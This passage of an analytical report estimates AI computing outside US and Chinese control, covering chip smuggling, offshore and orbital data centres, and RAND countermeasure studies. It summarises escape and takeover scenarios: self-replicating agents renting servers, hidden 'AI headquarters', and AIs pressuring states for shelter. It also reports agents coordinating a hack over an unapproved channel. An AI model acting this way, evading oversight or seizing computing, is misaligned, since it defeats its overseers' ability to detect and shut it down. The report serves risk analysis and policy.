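Epoch AI then lowered the total to account for allegations that may be false or exaggerated, and raised it to account for undetected smuggling. Suppose that half of the alleged 282,000 reached China. If investigators had found a quarter of all cases, which is about Epoch AI's median assumption, the true total would be 564,000. It would be 176,000 if they had found 80%, and 1.4 million if they had found only 10%. The full simulation gives a similar median of 530,000, with a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Most of the uncertainty comes from the detection rate, which Epoch AI based partly on evidence about tax evasion and corporate fraud.

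The estimate also depends heavily on two cases, the alleged Supermicro and Megaspeed diversions, which make up almost 90% of the total. Prosecutors say that Supermicro employees sent $2.5 billion of chips to a front company, but in the indictment they explicitly trace only $510 million of servers to China. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia had located only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 may have gone to China or elsewhere.

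Epoch AI's second method estimates sales on the Chinese black market by multiplying the number of sellers in 2024 (38 to 150) by the number of chips each might sell in a year (204 to 12,000), with adjustments for 2025. It then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. The median estimate is 700,000, with an even wider range, from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

The two methods agree fairly well, which supports the estimate somewhat. However, Epoch AI combined them by averaging random draws from each, which makes the final range narrower than either original. If both methods have a similar bias, for example because journalists focus on the largest dealers, the true range is wider. ChinaTalk's lower estimate of 452,000 isn't independent confirmation, because both estimates use earlier work by the Washington think tank CNAS. The estimates differ mainly in their assumptions about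 how many of the smuggled chips were newer, faster models.

### The gap in the trade figures

Nanos and colleagues think the problem is larger, writing that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. That would be about 1.2 million chips at the power an H100 server uses per chip, and newer chips would provide more computing for the same power. The figure is close to the top of Epoch AI's range, but it may include chips that arrived in 2026.

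Their public evidence is a gap in trade statistics. China's reported server imports from Taiwan are 75 times Taiwan's reported server exports to China. The gap arises because Taiwan records where it ships a server, while China records where the server was made. If a Taiwanese server goes to Malaysia and then to China, Taiwan records an export to Malaysia and China records an import from Taiwan.

This difference would exist even if all the trade were legal, and the customs category includes ordinary servers. Stronger evidence is that servers reaching China through Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, which is typical of AI servers and far too much for ordinary ones. Nanos and colleagues put the value of these servers at $11 billion or more in 2026. At $400,000 per server, $11 billion would buy about 27,500 servers, or 220,000 chips if each had eight. If those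 chips were B200s, they would equal about 550,000 H100s, somewhat more than the 480,000 that Epoch AI estimates smugglers brought in during 2025.

A high price doesn't prove that a shipment was illegal. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made it possible to license sales of H200-class chips to China, so some expensive servers could have been sold legally. Nanos and colleagues believe that the largest source of smuggled chips is re-export from the United States. If so, stricter licensing in Malaysia would not affect the largest part of the trade.

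### Will the new rule work better?

The rule had commercial effects before any court or inspector tested it. Besides Nvidia's halt to shipments to Southeast Asia, Dell and Supermicro reportedly told customers there that they couldn't deliver servers already on order. Banks put loans on hold, and data centres with Chinese tenants tried to sell their chips. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of the same article, reports that customers had delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion of cloud business. Large suppliers and banks could lose a lot in a dispute with the US government, so the rule can affect them even if BIS rarely inspects anyone.

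Smugglers are less likely to be put off. They already break the law, and Epoch AI notes that selling export-controlled chips isn't illegal inside China. The new rule could increase smuggling, because companies that lose their rented chips will want replacements. The tighter H20 controls of April 2025 had a similar effect, and the Financial Times reported that smugglers brought more than $1 billion of AI chips into China over the next three months.

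Inspections are only partly effective. Nvidia staff visited one Chinese buyer because its $120 million order was large enough to require a check on the installation, but Epoch AI lists the chips as smuggled. Inspectors who count the chips in a building can find that some are missing, as happened with Megaspeed, but they may arrive months after the chips have left.

The way the rule was made has also raised doubts. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it, which a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan they had never seen happen before. BIS therefore has to interpret and enforce a rule it did not design. The government also issued the 132-page rule without the usual period for public comment beforehand. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's statements about the legality of earlier rentals "contestable", so operators may challenge attempts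 to punish them for those rentals.

### What a licence can't undo

Export controls have the least effect on chips that are already in China. If the smuggled computing consisted of 660,000 H200s, it could hold about 82,500 copies of a trillion-weight model at 4 bits per weight and almost six million agents with long records. Smuggling has moved this computing from American to Chinese control, because the Chinese government can switch the chips off and the United States can't.

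A chip licence also has no effect on weights that anyone can download. If BIS forces a data centre operator in Johor to drop a Chinese customer, the customer can run the same open-weight model on chips in China, or below the licensing threshold in another country. It would keep its current model but lose speed and capacity, and perhaps the chance to train its next one.

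## How much computing lies outside the reach of the leading states?

Probably around 1% of the world's AI computing is in places where neither the United States nor China could easily have it switched off. This is a rough estimate from public data, and the true share could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 2.4%. A site counts as outside their reach if it is in a third country, no American or Chinese company operates it, and the host government doesn't cooperate closely with either state. The host government can still shut the site down, and in nearly every case the owner will eventually need new American chips.

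### Narrowing down the world total

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that only 12 to 16 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were running, because buyers need three to six months to install new chips. Sales had reached about 16 million by the third quarter of 2025, and at the 2.6-fold annual growth that Epoch AI found, they would reach roughly 42 million a year later. Most of those chips should be running by now, so 40 million is a reasonable round figure for the number running. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* puts the uncertainty in most of its estimates at a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, and doesn't subtract retired chips.

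Countries other than the United States and China have 18% of this computing according to customs data, or 10% according to an older count of known clusters in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). These shares amount to between 4 million and 7.2 million H100-equivalents.

American and Chinese companies run many of those sites. The country that hosts part of the AI supply chain is often not the home of the company that holds it. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, give Switzerland and Vietnam as opposite cases. Swiss companies hold nine positions in the chain, but Switzerland hosts only one, while Vietnamese companies hold one and Vietnam hosts four. Liu and Turobov warn that neither kind of link alone gives a government control. For data centres, the best evidence is still the survey by Richardson and colleagues, in which domestic companies operated 19% of AI projects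 outside the United States by value and another 25% had no identifiable operator. The independent share is therefore between 19% and 44%.

The last step is to remove states that cooperate closely with the United States or China. No dataset records which states do, so the estimate uses income as a crude substitute. Most high-income countries are American allies or, like the Gulf states, depend on American licences for their chips. Middle-income countries have about 30% of the co-location data centre capacity outside the United States and China, according to World Bank figures, and lower-middle-income countries alone have about 9%.

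| What remains | Share kept | Low estimate (H100-equivalents) | High estimate (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI computing | 100% | 40 million | 40 million |
| Outside the United States and China | 10–18% | 4 million | 7.2 million |
| Without an American or Chinese operator | 19–44% | 760,000 | 3.2 million |
| In states that don't cooperate closely with either | 9–30% | 70,000 | 950,000 |

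The high estimate is probably too high, because the co-location figures include ordinary servers. According to the World Bank, middle-income countries other than China and India have only 1% of the capacity of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers. Chinese companies also rent some of this computing, and Beijing can give those companies orders.

Malaysia makes the biggest difference to the result because its Nusajaya site has about 490,000 H100-equivalents, more than half of the high estimate. *O país improvável que virou um polo da corrida global da IA* (Satariano and Wu, 2026) reports that technology giants from both the United States and China are investing billions of dollars in the country's data centres. The day before the new American export rule took effect in November, Malaysia said that its data centres must comply with US chip rules (CNA, *Malaysia says data centres must comply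 with US AI chip rules*, 2026). Officially, then, Malaysia is cooperating, but some chips may have reached China anyway. By Epoch AI's count, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of corresponding exports. If Malaysia does cooperate, the high estimate falls by roughly half.

The rest is probably spread across countries such as India, Indonesia, Thailand, Vietnam, Brazil, Turkey and South Africa. India, which has a national computing programme, likely has the most, though it also works with the United States on many matters. Russia and Iran are harder to classify. Neither would take orders from the United States, but there is almost no public data on how many AI chips they have or how far China could influence what runs on them.

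### How many instances could 1% run?

One per cent of the 15 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI counted in January 2026 is 150,000, or 18,750 servers with eight chips each. One per cent of today's 40 million is 400,000, or 50,000 servers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 386,000 at the end of 2024 for all its research, training and products, so the computing outside the two states' reach may be about as much as OpenAI had then.

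The number of agents it could run depends heavily on the chips. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a test of how many agents a system can run at once. The test replays recorded sessions in which coding agents fixed problems in public software projects, with up to 200 turns per session and an average of about 27,000 tokens of input per request. It doubles the number of simultaneous agents until responses are too slow, then searches for the largest number that still meets the speed targets.

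Nvidia has published results for running DeepSeek V4 Pro, a large Chinese open-weight model, at a target of 30 tokens a second for each agent. One GB300, a recent Nvidia chip, could serve 57.5 agents at once, and one H200 could serve 1.4. An H200 counts as one H100-equivalent and a GB300 as about 2.5. The table uses these figures to convert several amounts of computing into numbers of agents.

| H100-equivalents | Agents if all chips are H200s | Agents if all chips are GB300s |
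|---|---|---|
| 70,000 (low estimate) | 98,000 | 1.6 million |
| 150,000 (1% of the January total) | 210,000 | 3.5 million |
| 400,000 (1% of the current total) | 560,000 | 9.2 million |
| 950,000 (high estimate) | 1.3 million | 22 million |

The H200 figures are probably too low. Nvidia's engineers tuned the software for the GB300, while Artificial Analysis did its own setup for the H200 and expects others could do better. An H200 server runs about 11 agents in this test, far fewer than the 71 long conversations that would fit in its memory alongside Mistral Large 4. This is partly because the test also requires quick answers. A separate test supports Nvidia's result for newer chips. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX* reports a load of 384 agent sessions on eight B300 chips, or 48 per chip.

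These numbers would be much lower with a more demanding model. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) estimated that the AI hardware that factories can produce from 2025 to 2027 could run about 1.9 billion agents with DeepSeek V4 Pro. With today's most capable models, the same hardware would provide as many working hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees, or about 33 to 167 million agents running day and night. DeepSeek's model therefore allows 11 to 57 times as many agents. By the same ratio, 400,000 H100-equivalents of GB300s would run 160,000 to 800,000 agents, instead of 9.2 million, if the model were as demanding as the most capable ones.

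Running each agent faster also reduces the number of agents a chip can run. At each step, the chip reads the model's weights from memory and can use that one reading for many agents. If each agent must get 100 tokens a second instead of 30, the chip has time for fewer agents per step, so each reading produces less text. Because this lowers the chip's total output, the number of agents would fall to less than a third.

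Even the smaller figures correspond to a large human workforce. An agent that never stops works 168 hours a week, about 4.2 times as long as a full-time employee. The 560,000 agents on H200s would work as many hours as about 2.4 million full-time employees, though they might work much faster or do worse work.

But most of these chips already have customers. Sevilla found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. Anyone who wanted to run a million agents in these countries would have to outbid banks, start-ups and government agencies, or take over machines they are using.

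### Gaming cards and home computers

The world total above includes only dedicated AI chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. It leaves out gaming graphics cards, although these do the same kind of arithmetic. Nvidia said in January 2024 that more than 100 million of its RTX cards were in use, including those in laptops and workstations.

A mid-range gaming card such as the RTX 4060 performs about 120 trillion 8-bit operations a second, or 6% of an H100's rated speed. If all 100 million cards were this fast, they would total 6 million H100-equivalents, 15 times the estimate of 400,000 above. The cards are in homes and offices all over the world.

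Memory limits gaming cards much more than speed does. Most have 8 to 16 gigabytes, so they can hold only small models.

| Hardware | Memory (gigabytes) | What it can run at 4 bits per weight |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary laptop | 16 | About 8 billion weights, slowly |
| Mid-range gaming card | 8 | About 8 billion weights |
| Top gaming card | 24–32 | About 30 billion weights |
| Workstation card | 96 | About 120 billion weights |
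| Seven workstation cards in one machine | 672 | Mistral Large 4, with a trillion weights |

The speed of a small model depends mainly on how fast the computer can read the model's weights. An 8-billion-weight model takes up about 4 gigabytes. The RTX 4060 graphics card reads 272 gigabytes a second, so it can produce at most 68 tokens a second for one user. A laptop without a graphics card reads perhaps 100 gigabytes a second and could reach 25 tokens a second. There are more than a billion personal computers in the world, so a very large number of machines could run some kind of agent. But such a small model would fail at most of the long tasks that are hard even for the best open-weight models.

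Running a model on many graphics cards connected over home internet is slow, as with the volunteer system Petals, even for models much smaller than Mistral Large 4. That model would need about 76 cards with 8 gigabytes of memory each. Workstations are a more realistic threat to state control, because one machine with seven good cards can run a strong model in an ordinary office.

An operator would also need access to the cards, which it could get by paying their owners or hacking their computers. In 2024 the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network of hijacked home computers with more than 19 million internet addresses, which shows that one group can secretly use machines on that scale. AI may make such break-ins cheaper. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 broke into six recent versions of the Firefox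 browser in an offline test, for about $1,000 each. The attacks could read a visitor's files, but running a model on the visitor's computer would require more control than that. An agent that used a gaming card day and night would also make the fan loud and the games slow, and the owner might well investigate.

### Data centres at sea

HavenCo was the best-known attempt to put computers beyond the reach of governments. It opened in 2000 on Sealand, a British gun platform from the Second World War about 12 kilometres off the coast of Suffolk. Roy Bates, a former army major, had occupied the platform in 1967 and declared it an independent country. In 1968 an English court ruled that it had no jurisdiction over an incident there, because the platform was outside Britain's territorial waters, which then extended three nautical miles.

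HavenCo's founders promised customers that no government could seize their servers. But Britain had already extended its waters to 12 nautical miles, which put Sealand inside them, and no country had recognised Sealand as a state. The company attracted only about a dozen customers, mostly online casinos. It depended on boats for supplies and on networks in other countries for its internet connection. One of the founders left in 2002 after disputes with the Bates family, and the service went offline in 2008 without Britain having to raid it.

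A modern version would need to be much farther out. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a coastal state has full authority within 12 nautical miles of shore and jurisdiction over platforms built for economic purposes within 200. The high seas begin beyond that, and a ship there is normally subject only to the state whose flag it flies. A warship from any country may board a ship that has no nationality, so an owner who refused to register a ship would have less protection.

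A data centre ship could register in a state such as Panama or Liberia, whose flags many foreign shipowners already use. It would then be legally outside American and Chinese territory, but it would still need fuel, spare parts and a network connection. Powering and cooling one megawatt of servers would take about six tonnes of diesel a day. If those servers used GB300s, they might run roughly 30,000 agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro. A 10-megawatt ship is technically quite feasible and could run 300,000. The flag state could order it to stop, and other governments could put pressure on the flag state, the fuel supplier and the satellite company.

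Underwater data centres have so far been built near land. Microsoft kept 864 servers on the seabed off Orkney, in Scotland, from 2018 to 2020, but later said it had no underwater data centres. In October 2025, a Chinese company finished the first part of a planned 24-megawatt centre off Shanghai. Both projects used seawater for cooling and were well within a state's authority.

### Data centres in orbit

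Companies want to put AI chips in orbit mainly for the sunlight, which is stronger than on the ground and almost constant in some orbits. In November 2025 the American start-up Starcloud launched a satellite with one H100 and used it to run a small Google model. Six months earlier, China had launched 12 satellites for a planned network of 2,800. Together, the 12 were rated at 5 quadrillion operations a second, about the same as two or three H100s. Google plans to launch two test satellites with its TPU chips by early 2027.

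Larger sites would need very large structures. A square metre of solar panel in orbit produces roughly 300 watts, so one megawatt takes more than 3,000 square metres, nearly half a football pitch. The International Space Station's solar panels provide about 100 kilowatts on average, enough for ten eight-chip H100 servers. A satellite also has to radiate all its heat into space, since there is no air or water to carry it away.

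A satellite is outside every country's territory but still under a state's jurisdiction. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the state that registers a space object keeps "jurisdiction and control" over it. The treaty also makes each state responsible for what its companies do in space, and requires it to authorise and supervise them. A satellite's owner can't simply choose a lenient registry, as a shipowner can, because only a launching state can register a satellite. A launching state is one that launches the satellite, arranges the launch, or provides the territory or facility for it. A small country could arrange a launch for a company, but it would then share liability for any damage the satellite caused.

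Police cannot enter a satellite to switch it off, so a government would order the operator to send a shutdown command, or order ground stations to stop exchanging data with it. If the operator had lost control, the satellite's computer could keep running for as long as its solar panels and chips lasted, but it would be of little use without a working radio link.

The biggest plans for computing in orbit would increase American power over computing. In January 2026 SpaceX asked the US communications regulator for permission to launch up to a million data centre satellites, and its owner, Elon Musk, has spoken of adding 100 gigawatts of computing a year. At the efficiency of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, 100 gigawatts would power about 120 million H100-equivalents, three times the current world total. SpaceX registers its present satellites in the United States. If it did the same with these, all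 of that computing would be under American jurisdiction.

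## Would AI instances spread across borders escape control, or stay under a few states?

Most AI instances would probably stay within reach of a few states, because most of the chips do. A much smaller number might survive a serious attempt to shut them down, and a government that protected them could keep many more running. Even the writers who worry most about escape accept that large server sites are easy to find, but they doubt that governments would notice the problem early enough and act together.

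### The case for escape

In the 2022 Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, argued in detail that AI systems with roughly human skills could overthrow humanity if they tried to do so together. He left aside why they might try. Training a model takes far more computation than running it, so the chips that trained it can then run many copies. Karnofsky assumed 10³⁰ operations for training and 10¹⁴ operations a second for each copy. On those assumptions, the computation used in training could run about 300 million copies for a year.

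Today's chips could do the arithmetic for a population of that size, but only if most of them were used. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second, enough for ten such copies at full speed, so the roughly 40 million H100-equivalents now running could run 400 million copies. Karnofsky's training run would take all those chips more than two and a half years at 30% of their rated speed. He was imagining a date around 2036, when one company might have that much computing power. Even then, the copies would depend on some of the largest sites in the world.

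Karnofsky accepts that people could shut down the few areas where most servers are. The AIs would therefore need what he calls an "AI headquarters", where they could run servers safely. Human allies might own the property for them, or a government might protect it. The AIs might also use their developer's own servers while appearing to do their assigned work. He thinks a fairly modest amount of property could house a huge population of AIs.

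The power needed to run AI agents depends on the model. One megawatt of recent Nvidia GB300 chips could run about 30,000 agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, so a million agents would need about 33 megawatts. Surveys of AI data centres often miss sites of that size. The most capable models need 11 to 57 times as much computing per agent, so a million agents would need between 370 and 1,900 megawatts. A site at the upper end would need twice the IT power of Colossus 2 in Tennessee. With today's chips, a hidden 33-megawatt site could therefore run a million fairly good agents or roughly 18,000 to 91,000 of the best ones.

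In *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, Segerie (2024) considers an AI that can copy itself to new computers, pay for them and change its behaviour to avoid being shut down. If a chip costs $1 an hour and the AI can reliably earn more than that, it can pay for another copy, which can do the same. Segerie expects the number of copies to level off eventually, and worries more about their persistence. If the model's weights are public, nobody can recall them, and the AI "only needs to persist in one place to spread again". He gives a 60% chance that an AI with the full ability to adapt and hide would start an irreversible, gradual loss of human control.

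Rent is now lower than in his example. In SemiAnalysis' test, one Nvidia B300 ran about 48 agent sessions at once with DeepSeek V4 Pro. A B300 cost $7.19 an hour in November 2026, or about 15 cents an hour per agent, which an agent doing useful paid work could easily earn. But anyone can run the same open-weight model, so if the work were very profitable, ordinary companies would do it too and bid up the price of chips. The agents would also have to rent whole servers, at about $500,000 a year for eight B300s. One surviving copy of the weights is enough to start again, but only if someone pays for the chips to run it.

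### Could governments lock down the supply of computing?

After Segerie's post, AI safety researchers argued about whether governments could stop such agents from buying or renting chips. Sceptics thought the agents would live on the fringes of society and fall behind the leading developers, which have far more computing. The more computing the agents used, the easier they would be to detect. One sceptic conceded that it would be hard to stop them from making money through crime, but thought it would be relatively easy to stop them from paying for computing.

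Others replied that many suppliers hardly check their customers. One participant had just rented 24 H100s without proving their identity. That is enough for about three copies of a trillion-weight model at 4 bits per weight, so the example shows only that small rentals were easy in 2024. The American export rule of November 2026 probably hasn't made them much harder, because it targets much larger rentals by Chinese companies. Even the participant who argued most carefully that rogue agents would be hard to eliminate thought the world could keep them out of most of the chip supply. The same participant expected the agents' position to worsen as governments tracked newer chips more closely.

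Some of the researchers also argued that if governments paused AI development, rogue agents might continue to improve while the companies could not. The sceptics answered that governments able to pause the companies could also restrict the agents. That may be too optimistic, because scattered agents may lack the known offices and employees that a company has. But during a pause the agents could no longer count on companies to publish better open-weight models, and would have to train their own with whatever chips they had.

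Some participants doubted that governments would even try to control AI instances that spread across borders. One knew of no law anywhere against an AI operating by itself if it breaks no other laws. A few thousand agents that quietly sold programming work might look like a small business, and officials might see no reason to hunt for them until they did serious harm.

### What a large population needs

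Whoever runs them, AI instances need chips, power, operators and money, and some government can withhold each of these.

| Need | Who can withhold it | What weakens this control |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | The United States, by refusing licences; the host, by seizing them | Installed chips can work for about four years |
| Power | The host government | Sites with their own generators; many small sites |
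| An operator | The host and the operator's home government | The operator may not know who the customer is |
| Money | Governments with authority over banks and payment companies | Cryptocurrency; people who pay on the AI's behalf |

If a population of AI instances were spread evenly over ten countries, each host government could stop a tenth of it. The United States could restrict chip supplies to nearly all ten, but most of the host governments would have to cooperate to stop the whole population soon.

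The cost of running a large population of AI agents would make it visible. At 15 cents per agent-hour, a million agents on DeepSeek's model would cost about $1.3 billion a year. An organisation spending that much would have many suppliers, and at least some would want to know who was paying. A thousand agents would cost only $1.3 million a year and could easily pass for an ordinary start-up.

Carl Shulman, who has long written about AI risk, said in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, that large server farms are identifiable and more vulnerable than small ones, so AIs trying to take over would probably start in secret if they could. He thought the centralised supply chain was useful mainly because governments could use it to regulate AI before AIs gained control of the servers. He thought it would offer much less protection if AIs already had that control and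 people kept building more servers.

### Four ways that instances might survive

| Where the instances run | Who could shut them down | What would have to be true for them to last |
|---|---|---|
| A closed model in its developer's data centres | The developer, its home government and the host | Nobody notices, or the developer has lost control of its systems |
| An open-weight model on rented servers | Each operator and host government | The agents have an income, and can find new servers faster than authorities close the old ones |
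| Small models on dispersed hardware | The owners of the machines, one at a time | Small models become good enough, and owners don't notice them |
| Servers protected by a willing government | That government, or a rival prepared to attack | The host keeps its power supply and chips working and can deter attacks |

**A closed model in its developer's data centres** is within easy reach of the law, but someone has to notice that it is misbehaving. In early 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI risks, worked with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on a pilot assessment of "rogue deployments", in which agents run inside a company without its permission (*Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, 2026). In its *June 2026 progress report* (2026), METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become "substantially more plausible in the coming months".

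The same year, OpenAI's agents used an unapproved message board to coordinate a hack of the model-sharing company Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reports that about 700 agents found a way to communicate although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. The hack lasted several days, so a developer that can switch off its agents won't necessarily do so quickly.

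AIs that had secretly taken control of their servers might have little reason to leave. Shulman pointed out that people would go on supplying them with power and new chips. If the AIs escaped abroad, they would give up the best computing in the world for something much worse.

Agents running an open-weight model on rented servers would have to keep earning money and finding suppliers while avoiding attention, and this would get harder as their numbers grew. A few hundred might manage it for a long time. A million would need dozens of megawatts even on efficient chips, and many suppliers would have to rent to them without asking who they were.

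Nobody could turn off all the instances at once if they ran on **gaming cards and home computers**. Authorities would have to clean up one machine at a time, so Segerie's comparison of self-copying AI to an endemic virus fits this case best. But these machines can hold only small models, which fail at most long tasks. Better compression could change that. Shulman expects that a small model trained to imitate a large one could keep many specialised skills, though not all of the large model's abilities. An agent that needs to do only one job may therefore become hard to eliminate well before a generally capable one.

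### Why would a government shelter them?

A willing government would remove many of these problems. It could provide land and electricity, refuse foreign requests for help, and stop its police from investigating. Shulman suggested that AIs that had escaped their developer might offer advanced technology to states that were behind in AI or internationally isolated, in exchange for server farms. He named North Korea as an example and thought that Russia or China might also be interested. The AIs could add that another country would accept if this one refused, or that the leading powers would soon be too far ahead to catch.

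Patel doubted that any government would be so stupid. Shulman replied that the AIs would be skilled negotiators, could offer benefits that were easy to check, and might threaten leaders who refused. He compared the situation to the Spanish conquest of Mexico, in which most of the people who overthrew the Aztecs belonged to local groups allied with a small Spanish force. The Spanish later subjugated those allies too.

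The countries with the most reason to accept such a deal probably have few chips. An isolated government could offer the AIs safety, but it would still have to smuggle in most of the hardware. A government hosting a large foreign-owned site could seize it. A site as large as Nusajaya in Malaysia, with about 490,000 H100-equivalents, could run nearly 700,000 agents on DeepSeek's model even if its chips were no more efficient than H200s. But the host would then lose its legal supply of American chips. If world capacity kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the site's share of it would fall from 1.2% to 0.5% after one year and 0.2% after two.

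China is the exception. It has about 1.8 million H100-equivalents at home by ChinaTalk's estimate, some chip production of its own and several developers of strong open-weight models. The United States couldn't switch off AI systems that China decided to protect, but those systems would still be under a leading state's control, at least at first.

A host government can keep control only while it can cut the power without doing itself unacceptable harm. It could easily shut down a site that sold programming work abroad. A shutdown would be much harder if the same AIs ran its air defences, and harder still if its officials believed that a rival would attack during the shutdown. In Shulman's scenario, the AIs ask for server farms that they control themselves. A government that agreed might not be able to reverse the decision.

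Other states could use force against a protected site. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) discusses "mutually assured AI malfunction", a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang in which states would sabotage a rival's aggressive attempt to dominate others through AI. The threat of sabotage could also discourage a small country from sheltering rogue AIs, since large data centres are hard to defend, as the Iranian drone strikes on Amazon's sites in the Gulf showed. Attacking a country with nuclear weapons would be much riskier.

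### Trying to stop a rogue AI everywhere at once

RAND, an American research organisation that advises governments, has studied what the United States could do if a dangerous AI had already spread around the world. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) looked for methods that could work globally and that the United States could use quickly without other countries' help.

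| Option | How it might work | Main problems |
|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic pulse | Nuclear explosions in space damage electronics on the ground | Uncertain effect, huge damage to society, risk of nuclear war |
| Global internet shutdown | Instances can no longer spread or coordinate online | Too many networks and routes; people need the internet too |
| Specialised AI tools | Programs spread to infected computers and compete with the rogue AI or delete it | Largely hypothetical; people might lose control of them |

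A single nuclear explosion would produce a strong electromagnetic pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer estimates that it would take 50 to 100 explosions to cover the mainland United States and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. Buildings also protect electronics, and windowless metal walls can weaken the pulse tenfold, so large data centres might survive while the power grid around them failed. Other governments could mistake the explosions for a nuclear attack.

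The internet has no global off switch. The United States has some influence over the system that turns website names into numerical addresses, because nine of the 12 organisations that run its central servers are American. But other computers keep copies of the address records, so most lookups would continue for about a day after those servers were shut down, and an AI might not need the names at all. Cutting physical connections would be even harder, because there are more than 1,500 exchange points and over 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some important groups of cables could disrupt most traffic. This might stop the AI from spreading further, but wouldn't remove it from the computers it was already on.

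Vermeer considers AI tools relatively more likely to work. One kind, "digital vermin", would copy itself from computer to computer and use up the processing power the rogue AI needed. Another, "hunter/killer AI", would find the rogue AI's copies and delete them. Governments could run these tools on whole data centres, while the rogue AI might have to gather computing power from many places. But a tool capable enough to defeat the rogue AI might also be hard to control.

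Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable, that governments should plan together before a crisis, and that prevention matters most. But he is considering a very hard case, in which the AI could survive without human maintainers. Today's clusters need constant repairs, as Meta found when it trained Llama 3. He also deliberately leaves out local measures such as cutting power to data centres, and notes that authorities would probably prefer those if they knew where the AI was. His study gives good reason to doubt that one country could eliminate a widely scattered AI, but it is less relevant to AI instances that mostly run in known data centres.

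### What officials did in an exercise

*Infinite Potential*, by another RAND team (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), describes four two-hour simulations of such a crisis, starting in spring 2025. In each, 11 to 14 players took the roles of senior US national security officials advising the president.

The crisis in the scenario began with a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure that killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks occurred around the world, and nobody knew who was responsible. A week into the crisis, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents were spreading through computer systems worldwide and had begun to take over factories, but their motives were unknown.

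The players' response depended on who they thought had attacked. If they blamed China, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to deter or pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted China's help to lock down networks before the agents spread further. Smith and colleagues found that the players thought they could not do both, because the United States could hardly mobilise against China while seeking its close cooperation. The players therefore wanted a much faster way to trace an AI attack to its source.

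The players also looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised and strengthening the defences of important infrastructure. But they didn't know which systems were most vulnerable or how the government could shut down some without shutting down all. Many of those systems belonged to private companies, some of them foreign. In all four exercises, players wanted plans for targeted shutdowns and a prearranged back channel to China for discussing rogue AI.

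Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread so far. The designers had written that spread into the scenario, so the exercises aren't evidence that real agents could achieve it. Only 17 of the 50 players were current or former government officials, and 11 of those were in one exercise. The other 33 players were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Nobody played the Chinese government, so the exercises couldn't show whether Beijing would have answered a request for help. The finding about attribution is more convincing, since players in every group saw that the right response could depend on who the attacker was.

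### Is rivalry a larger gap than geography?

Rivalry between states protects large populations of AI instances from shutdown much more than geography does. Probably only about 400,000 H100-equivalents are in places where neither the United States nor China could easily have them switched off. China has more than four times as many that the United States can't switch off, and the United States has about 29 million that China can't switch off. The two countries host more than three-quarters of the world's AI computing and have authority over many of the operators elsewhere. If both ordered a shutdown, most instances would stop within days.

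Either country would lose a lot by shutting down its AI systems alone. If all AI computing in the United States stopped and the rest of the world's continued, China's share of the computing still running would more than triple. An American president who wasn't sure that a rogue AI was responsible, or that China would shut down its own systems too, would have a strong reason to wait. Chinese leaders might suspect that an American warning about rogue AI was a trick to make them switch off their data centres. Shulman sees this distrust as the main opportunity for AIs that want to bargain with governments, even though all the major powers would prefer not to lose control to AI.

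Rivalry between states has also made some kinds of escape harder. The United States restricts and tracks advanced chips largely because it competes with China, and those measures make it harder for anyone else to build a large hidden cluster. A state that fears its rivals' AI also has a reason to watch their data centres closely. But competition has also encouraged smuggling and gives governments a reason to keep using a system they don't fully trust.

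Geography matters more for small groups of agents. A few thousand could run in an office building in a country friendly with both the United States and China because nobody had noticed them. Better relations between the two powers wouldn't reveal the agents, but they might help investigators share what they knew. The host government could shut the agents down within hours of finding them, but copies could already be running in another country.
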